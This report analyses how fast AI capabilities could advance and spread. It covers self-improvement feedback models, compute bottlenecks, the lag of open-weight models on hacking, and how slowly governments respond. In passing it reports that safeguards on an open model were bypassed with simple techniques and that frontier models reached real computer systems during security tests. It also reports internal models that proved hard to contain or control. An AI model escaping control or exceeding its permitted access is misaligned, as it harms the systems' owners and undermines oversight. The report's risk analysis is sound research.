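Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, start from similar data and adjust it step by step. In computer vision, each doubling of the number of researchers produced about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency.

| Adjustment | *r* after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
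| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are close to guesses, and small changes to them matter. The second row doubles *r*, and the factor of two is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 with the other steps unchanged brings the final figure to about 1.0, the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

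Their scenario begins when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant, and nobody pauses for safety checks. They estimate that software would at first improve 8 times as fast as before, with a range from 2 to 32. After running the model many times with different values, they give these rough probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Happens within a year | Happens within four months |
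|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

With their middle values, the loop itself barely accelerates progress, since each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. Most of the gain comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. If that pace held for a year, it would produce eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of AI progress because software has supplied about half of the total. That resembles a change in growth rate more than a jump. Even ten years of progress in one year would put AI only nine years ahead of trend, just short of the ten that AI Impacts requires.

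*AI 2027* assumes faster progress. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, it fits ten years of progress into 13 months, and they see about a 20% chance of something faster. The scenario's forecasts were revised to earlier dates during 2026, which brings forward the start of the feedback loop but does not change how fast it would run.

Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, also includes hardware, rising investment and partial automation. Sarma and colleagues report that under many assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years. In many runs, AI has transformed the world by the time it reaches full human level, much as Christiano expects. The result depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over research tasks, which is one of the least certain inputs.

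These studies are not independent. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Parker Whitfill, an economist who helped estimate the λ and β in that paper, also worked with Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them.

### When researchers outnumber the chips

The strongest objection to the idea that AI research by AI could make progress abrupt is that research requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A company could therefore gain a million AI researchers without gaining any chips to test their ideas on.

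How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If *L* is research labour, *K* is computing power, and the two have equal weight, research effort is:

(½ × *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. The table shows what happens if research labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same.

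| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the main version of their analysis, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, computing power may remain a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes these findings as inconclusive.

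Defenders of the loop reply that researchers can often use small experiments to predict results at a larger scale. *AI 2027* cites interviews with AI researchers, who thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress 40% more slowly. In the equally weighted formula above, the same cut would slow research by 57% if σ were 2 and by 82% if σ were 0.5. If the researchers are right, computing power is a milder constraint than in any row of the table. But they were guessing about the effect of having fewer chips, which may be a poor guide to the effect of adding millions of researchers.

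More efficient experiments may not solve the problem either. If better software halves the computing power an experiment needs, it also lets the company train a more advanced model with the same chips. Experiments that have to match that model may then need as much computing power as before.

A related objection is that some software improvements help only on larger machines. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts annual gains in pretraining efficiency at 2.5 times for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, those gains might run out. But researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because their companies kept buying larger ones. If they had the same chips every year, they would have reason to look for other methods.

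A large training run can also take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model, or by using more efficient training to shorten the run. When Davidson and Houlden allowed for retraining, their broad conclusion stayed the same.

AI may also be unable to do some parts of the work. If a system uses equal resources for two processes and AI makes only one of them far more efficient, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could still surprise a regulator, but it would end unless AI could also improve the other process.

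Running more copies of an AI does not help with a task that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates software that makes AI cheaper to run from software that makes it more capable, because only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need people. Chan and colleagues reply that, in theory, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome these bottlenecks. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

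Finally, AI progress could speed up only on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, including parts of AI research. A health agency might then see little change for some time, while an agency responsible for computer security would have to respond immediately.

### Speed-ups measured so far

Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up research is poor. METR (2026) notes that experiments comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI are very hard to run. People's own estimates of the speedup call for caution. In the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

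The tools have improved since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models do speed up software developers, although METR has doubts about reusing the same trial method. Other figures from 2026 are higher, but most come from users or from companies that sell AI. The table uses figures collected by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Period | Result |
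|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates, METR survey | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | April 2026 | About 4 times as productive |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8 times |
| Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions | 2025 to April 2026 | AI won 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% in April 2026 |
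| Anthropic research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | March to August 2026 | From 1% to 26% |

More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. If people spent no time on the 26% of work that AI completed and did everything else at their old speed, they would get through about 35% more work. In practice AI also helps with the other 74%, but experienced researchers can still complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that GPT-6 fails.

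Cunningham and colleagues asked whether gains of this size are enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the result must be above 1:

- the return on research effort, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year
- the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
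- the number of index points gained for each 2.7-fold improvement in software efficiency, which they put at 6.5

The productivity gain per point must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as staff estimated, the gain was about 9% per point. If it only doubled, which is closer to the METR survey's result, the gain was about 4%. Both are below 15%, so on these figures AI research is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

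But the margin is thin. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity stayed flat for the first eight points and quadrupled over the next eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate puts the yearly gain in software efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return on effort is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The calculation is therefore much more useful for identifying what to measure than for reassurance.

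### What forecasters expect

Surveys on the speed of takeoff have been small. Davidson and Houlden relied partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who were asked how much faster overall AI progress would be with 30 fast AI systems for every human researcher. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14, so the result depended on how the question was asked.

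In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it an 8% chance.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast is compatible with the lower numbers in the pilot study, because AI could do all the research without tripling the pace if ideas were getting harder to find. But the pilot forecasts predate METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. That finding concerns one company and a different measure, but it still gives anyone who forecast 8% in 2025 good reason to reconsider.

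### Observations that would separate the views

The share of AI research done by AI, the most obvious measure to watch, can mislead. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace as problems get harder. A better test is whether software progress speeds up while growth in staff and computing power does not. OpenAI's rapid fall in pretraining loss in 2026 does not meet this test, because the company may have been using up a backlog of research and spare computing power.

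*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests checking whether simple scaling models still predict performance, and treats accurate predictions as a sign of normal progress. This test would miss the kind of acceleration that Shah and colleagues consider plausible, because a scaling model relates performance to inputs and can stay accurate while the inputs grow ten times as fast.

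Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test whether chips are the bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, and it would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The case for an abrupt takeoff becomes much weaker if extra researchers achieve little without extra chips, and stronger if small experiments keep predicting correctly what works in the largest models.

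Outsiders would also need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on the cost of running AI researchers, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Data from one company may not be enough, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when companies share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is.

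The most direct evidence would be a series of doublings in software efficiency, each shorter than the last. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling takes four and a half months. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the third doubling would be complete after ten and a half months, compared with thirteen and a half if progress were steady. Published estimates of software efficiency differ by far more than that, so an outside observer would struggle to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. About six months after the third doubling, progress would reach ten times its old pace.

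## How long a capability takes to get from the laboratory into wide use

A sudden advance in a laboratory often does no harm until people outside start using it. If it takes ten years to spread, governments may have plenty of time to react, even if nobody saw it coming. But a company that delays release by keeping an advance to itself can leave everyone else unaware that they need to prepare.

### Forty years from power station to production line

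*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that AI will spread slowly. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguishes three processes. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion occurs as people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan applies this to programming. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are a product. Diffusion begins with individuals making simple apps, and might end with software tailored to each user. Tests of AI models measure only the invention, so a model's scores can jump long before anyone has a useful product.

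Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years. A typical factory ran all its machines from one steam engine through a system of shafts and belts, and owners who simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production. Companies had to work out the new layouts, and new ways of training and managing workers, by trial and error.

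Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, with use trailing what is technically possible by decades. They are also unimpressed by the early uptake of AI. A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, but most used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

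Evidence from 2026 on the speed of adoption is mixed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, which is huge for a company founded in 2021 but less than 0.1% of world output. Adoption has been very quick in some software work, including at Anthropic itself, where AI now writes most of the code. But an AI developer is among the most eager users of AI, and its programmers did not have to rebuild physical facilities before adopting it.

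*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. AI might also shorten the delay, because it can write much of the software that connects it to a company's systems, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory.

Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from caution, regulation and the difficulty of reorganising work. These may slow adoption in hospitals and factories, but a criminal ignores caution and regulation and has little work to reorganise.

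### How far behind the downloadable models are

For misuse, the relevant delay is the time until an attacker can get hold of a capable model. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls it the adaptation buffer. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes it as society's chance to build resilience against misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands for good. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to work on adaptation as well as on restricting what models can do.

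The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* gives a reason to doubt that restriction alone would work. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was possible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model without needing a comparable ingredient.

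Researchers measure the buffer by taking a downloadable ("open") model and finding when the best closed model, available only through its developer, first scored as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, including Barry's for hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, an American government testing centre, made its own estimate for GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made estimates for the same model and one from DeepSeek in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The most recent general comparison is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

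| Source | Ability | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
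| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

All of these are shorter than the 15 months that America's workplace safety agency needed for its fastest standard.

The two figures in the last row describe the same model. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is therefore low on release day and grows until a better open model appears. If a new leading open model arrived every three months, each two months behind on release, the lag would range from two to five months and average three and a half. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

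The lag in months between leading and open models also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its capabilities index, so the leading models were gaining about two points a month. If they had gained four points a month, the same gap would have been a lag of two months. Faster progress by the leading models can leave institutions less time to react even if the gap in ability stays the same.

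A single jump in capability could lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Suppose open models are 8 points behind a closed model and improve by two points a month, so they need four months to reach its level. If the closed model suddenly gains another 10 points, they need nine months. This assumes that open-model developers keep to their old pace, but they might speed up once a rival has shown what is possible.

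Test scores probably understate how long open models take to catch up. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. But according to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used it for economically valuable work, and it took until the summer of 2026 for open models to become capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

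Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 550 gigabytes, and a top gaming graphics card holds 32. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on such a card, then priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer. An attacker who can't wait can rent a bigger machine, but the rental company could notice.

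Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If hacking follows the same trend as the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests they studied, an attack that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost $100 to $200 in a year.

### Hacking in 2026

Hacking is the one dangerous capability whose spread is recent and fairly well dated.

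| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general sale |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI will transform hacking within months |
| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, then publishes its weights |
| September | AI-assisted attacks begin a marked rise, by the later British account |
| 4 November | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
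| 24 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports the rise |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase.

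Less than five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model beat two leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities and came just behind them at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. It was probably still weaker than Mythos Preview, since Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts it level with models from early in the year.

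AISI ranks the April advances, by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, so they test whether a jump gives defenders extra time. AISI measures this ability on simulated corporate networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July no open model it had tested came near the April level, and AISI declined to predict when one would. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi, a November model, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a June model, on three new networks. The lag was five months, so the jump gave defenders little or no extra time.

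The attacks are harder to attribute. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC blames ready-made hacking frameworks combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Software companies wrote these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The frameworks are the product in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, and criminals adopted them within months. Measuring the buffer up to the release of the first good open model overestimates it if attackers can already buy access to a closed one.

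However, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but had gained no new ability. They may not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. Axios reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government, using open AI agents, before GLM-5.3's weights were public. If a model like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was good enough, the warning time was about ten months, compared with five months counting from Mythos Preview.

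Defenders did use some of that time. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published in September 2026, reports that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reports that the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Both articles say that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated a marked rise to September, so even an agency that was looking for the change took about two months to report it.

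A security fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model identified the flaw behind a fix and built an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases. The delay before a capability is in wide use therefore has to be long enough for defenders to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair onto millions of computers.

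Many organisations are slow to put new capabilities into use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The same article reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, so open models can also help defenders. The NCSC says standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Much of the damage so far therefore comes from neglect that began long before AI.

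A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October became known as "Black October", and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that emergency response teams were under strain. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned in November that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If that is right, operators of power and water systems will have had at most about two years and seven months of warning, counting from Mythos Preview.

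### Models that stay inside the company

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely, and some want to keep future models for internal use only.

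Keeping a model internal gives its developer more time to study it but can leave everyone else less time to prepare. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that can disable power grids, and an open model will match it in October whatever the developer does. The developer has nine months to work with in any case. Grid operators have the same nine months if the developer announces the result at once, three if it waits until July, and none if it never tells anyone, because the open model is then the first public sign of the capability.

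Withholding a model might also delay the open model that would match it, because developers of open models can learn from a released system, for example by training on its answers. Nobody has measured how long this delay would be. Other large companies may be able to catch up without learning from a released system. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a model has typically held it for about seven weeks.

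The published lags start from public release, so they miss any earlier period of internal use. If a closed model was used inside its company for three months before release, and an open model matched it four months after release, the capability took seven months to spread, and outsiders had four of those months to react.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that a company can announce a capability without selling it. Defenders learned on 7 April what they had to prepare for, and some were selected to use the model themselves. Outsiders get this warning only if the company recognises the danger and chooses to publicise it. Otherwise they may learn of the capability as late as President Truman learned of the atomic bomb.

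### How many people have to use it

Mass unemployment from AI would require thousands of employers to reorganise their work, so factory electrification, which took decades, is a sensible comparison, even if AI spreads faster. It is also a sensible comparison for widespread dependence on chatbots or a gradual loss of skills. Public statistics can show such changes while they are still small.

The rise in ordinary hacking required far fewer people, perhaps a few thousand criminals with cheap tools. The time open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones and the falling price of computing are better guides to its timing than any survey of office workers.

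A slow average rate of adoption doesn't protect against harms that a single group can cause. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises the concern that a terrorist organisation could develop a weapon of mass destruction using a capable model on its own machines, where no AI company could detect it. The group would still need materials and laboratory skills, and lacking these may delay it more than lacking a model.

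Wider access still matters for such harms, because it raises the odds that somebody dangerous is among the users. In this invented example, one person in 10,000 would use a model for a catastrophic attack and could carry it out:

| People with access | Chance that at least one would attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

In a country of 50 million people, 10,000 users are 0.02% of the population. A survey of AI adoption would round that share to zero, even though the chance of an attack is already above 50% at that point.

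A model can also cause trouble before it has any outside users. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The adaptation buffer does not help against such accidents, because the harm can happen inside the laboratory or start there before anyone outside knows the model exists.

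## How quickly institutions have responded to AI

By most estimates, a downloadable model matches the leading closed one within two to seven months. Few institutions have produced anything binding on AI in that time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Italy took four months to restrict it. China took eight and a half months to bring rules for such systems into force, and the European Union took 32 months to impose its first duties on the companies that build them. Some responses in 2026 took only days, but several were non-binding statements.

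### Six milestones and four governments

The 2026 LessWrong post *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* has the widest set of measurements. It covers six milestones in language models, driverless cars and protein prediction. For each one, it measures the time from the capability's public debut to the first official recognition and the first binding rule in China, the European Union, the United States and Britain. That makes 24 possible lags, many of which had not ended by 31 December 2025, when the data stops.

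The post treats these unfinished cases as right-censored, meaning the true lag is known only to be longer than the time so far. Suppose a government regulated three capabilities after 5, 9 and 20 months, and has still not regulated two others after 40 and 60 months. Dropping the unfinished cases gives a median of 9 months, which makes the government look faster than it is. Keeping them gives a median of 20 months, however long the last two take. If more than half of the cases are unfinished, as they are for the United States and Britain, only a minimum for the median is known.

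Governments often recognised a new capability quickly, and most of the delay came between recognition and a binding rule. For China, the post gives two medians for the whole process, 31 months in an analysis that combines the milestones and 10.2 months in one that apparently counts each milestone separately.

The choice between counting milestones separately and collapsing them matters because one rule can count as the response to several milestones. China's measures on generative AI took effect five months after GPT-4 appeared and eight and a half months after ChatGPT, so counting separately gives two fast responses. Collapsing presumably merges the language models into one case that starts with the earliest, GPT-3, which was published in May 2020. China's earlier rules on synthetic media took effect 31 months later, in January 2023, and that interval matches the longer median.

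The European range also depends on the starting date. The post puts the median response time between 32.1 and 62.2 months. The lower figure is the time from ChatGPT's launch to 2 August 2025, when the first duties for general-purpose models began, and the higher one fits the same end date counted from GPT-3. If response time starts at the first usable signal, the longer figures for both governments are more accurate, because regulators could have studied GPT-3 in 2020, although few people outside the field were asking them to.

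Lags also varied by subject. China had binding rules for driverless cars nine and a half months after the milestone in the post, and the United States had them after two years. No government had a binding rule aimed at protein-prediction tools by the end of 2025, five years after AlphaFold 2's debut.

The post describes these timelines as compressed compared with the 23 years between the first flight and American federal aviation law. But this comparison makes AI regulation look too fast, because it counts from ChatGPT, which was not the first major advance in AI. The post reports no known direct regulatory response to AlexNet in 2012, and China's generative AI rules came almost 11 years after it.

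Lags are also longer when measured from a different starting point to a stricter endpoint. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, a dataset from a small project, measures the time from the first public documentation of an AI failure until an enforcement body can act on it. The median is about 67 months. It would be unwise to rely on that number, but the dataset includes the time from enactment to working enforcement, which the LessWrong post leaves out.

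### The year after ChatGPT

ChatGPT offers the best comparison between governments because all of them saw it on the same day.

| Government | Measure | Days after launch | Authority used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Temporary ban | 120 | Existing European privacy law |
| China | Generative AI rules in force | 258 | New rules from an existing regulator |
| United States | Executive order | 334 | Existing law on defence production |
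| European Union | Political agreement on the AI Act | 373 | New legislation, proposed in April 2021 |

The four totals match the official dates, which run from 30 March to 8 December 2023, but one intermediate date is wrong. The post puts China's draft rules at roughly 170 days, although the regulator published them on 11 April 2023, which was day 132.

The bigger problem is that the list's four events are at different stages. Italy's order immediately led OpenAI to block Italian users, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with new privacy information and age checks. The European agreement did not immediately affect any company.

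China's rules changed what companies do before launching an AI service. If a service could shape public opinion, they must file it with the internet regulator and it must pass a security assessment. By April 2026, 868 services had completed the process, according to IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026). These filings are better evidence of changed behaviour than exists for most AI rules, but counting them can't show whether the services became safer.

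China also had a head start. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* notes that China's regulator issued its rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The rules suited a narrower technology that few people used, and the regulator replaced their approach within nine months. The second set was probably faster to write because the regulator had recent rules to build on.

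The American order came next and lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A president can issue such an order alone and revoke it just as quickly, so the speed of the response is a poor guide to how long the protection will last. Some American states have since passed laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, mentions laws on frontier models in California and New York. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release and one day after the post's data ends.

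### Europe's moving deadlines

The date of the AI Act depends on which of its duties one has in mind.

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its full enforcement role | 63 |
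| 2 December 2026 | Developers must mark AI-generated content | 67 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products begin | 87 |

The last three dates result from a postponement. The high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The postponement took the Union about eight months, compared with more than three years to enact the original duties.

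There was a good reason for the delay, since the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards before the rules applied. Even so, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will take effect more than six and a half years after they were proposed, nearly as long as the average wait for an American workplace safety standard.

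The same amendment shows that Europe can move faster on a narrow question. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes two new bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. Both apply from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that rules which take years cannot govern technologies that change in months. In the 51 months between the proposal of the EU AI Act and its first duties for general-purpose models, METR's time horizon would have grown about 150-fold if it doubled every seven months. The argument is weaker for laws that ban a result, such as intimate images, as the older laws on embryo editing showed.

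### How officials reacted to Claude Mythos

The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities was much faster. Although no law required it to, Anthropic kept the model from general sale on 7 April 2026 and gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) noted the same day that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

Also on 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Two circumstances helped keep the recognition lag to zero days. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out, so officials knew about it before the public announcement.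 Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for another meeting.

Britain's financial sector took 15 days to make a public statement. On 22 April, a group convened by the Bank of England met and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The industry may well have been prepared, but the declaration neither tested that readiness nor changed anyone's defences.

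The White House took 56 days to respond, and its scheme was voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June invited developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and that the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. The order also disclaimed any authority to require licences, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

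Eight days later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding directive requiring civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in their systems within three days. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) lists the factors that set each deadline, including whether attackers can reach the flaw from outside and whether they can automate the attack. An agency that cannot repair a system in time may disable it or take it off the internet, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. The directive came 64 days after the Mythos announcement and covers only the government's own computers, not those of hospitals or water companies.

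The fastest binding response came two days later, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and shut down both models for everyone that evening.

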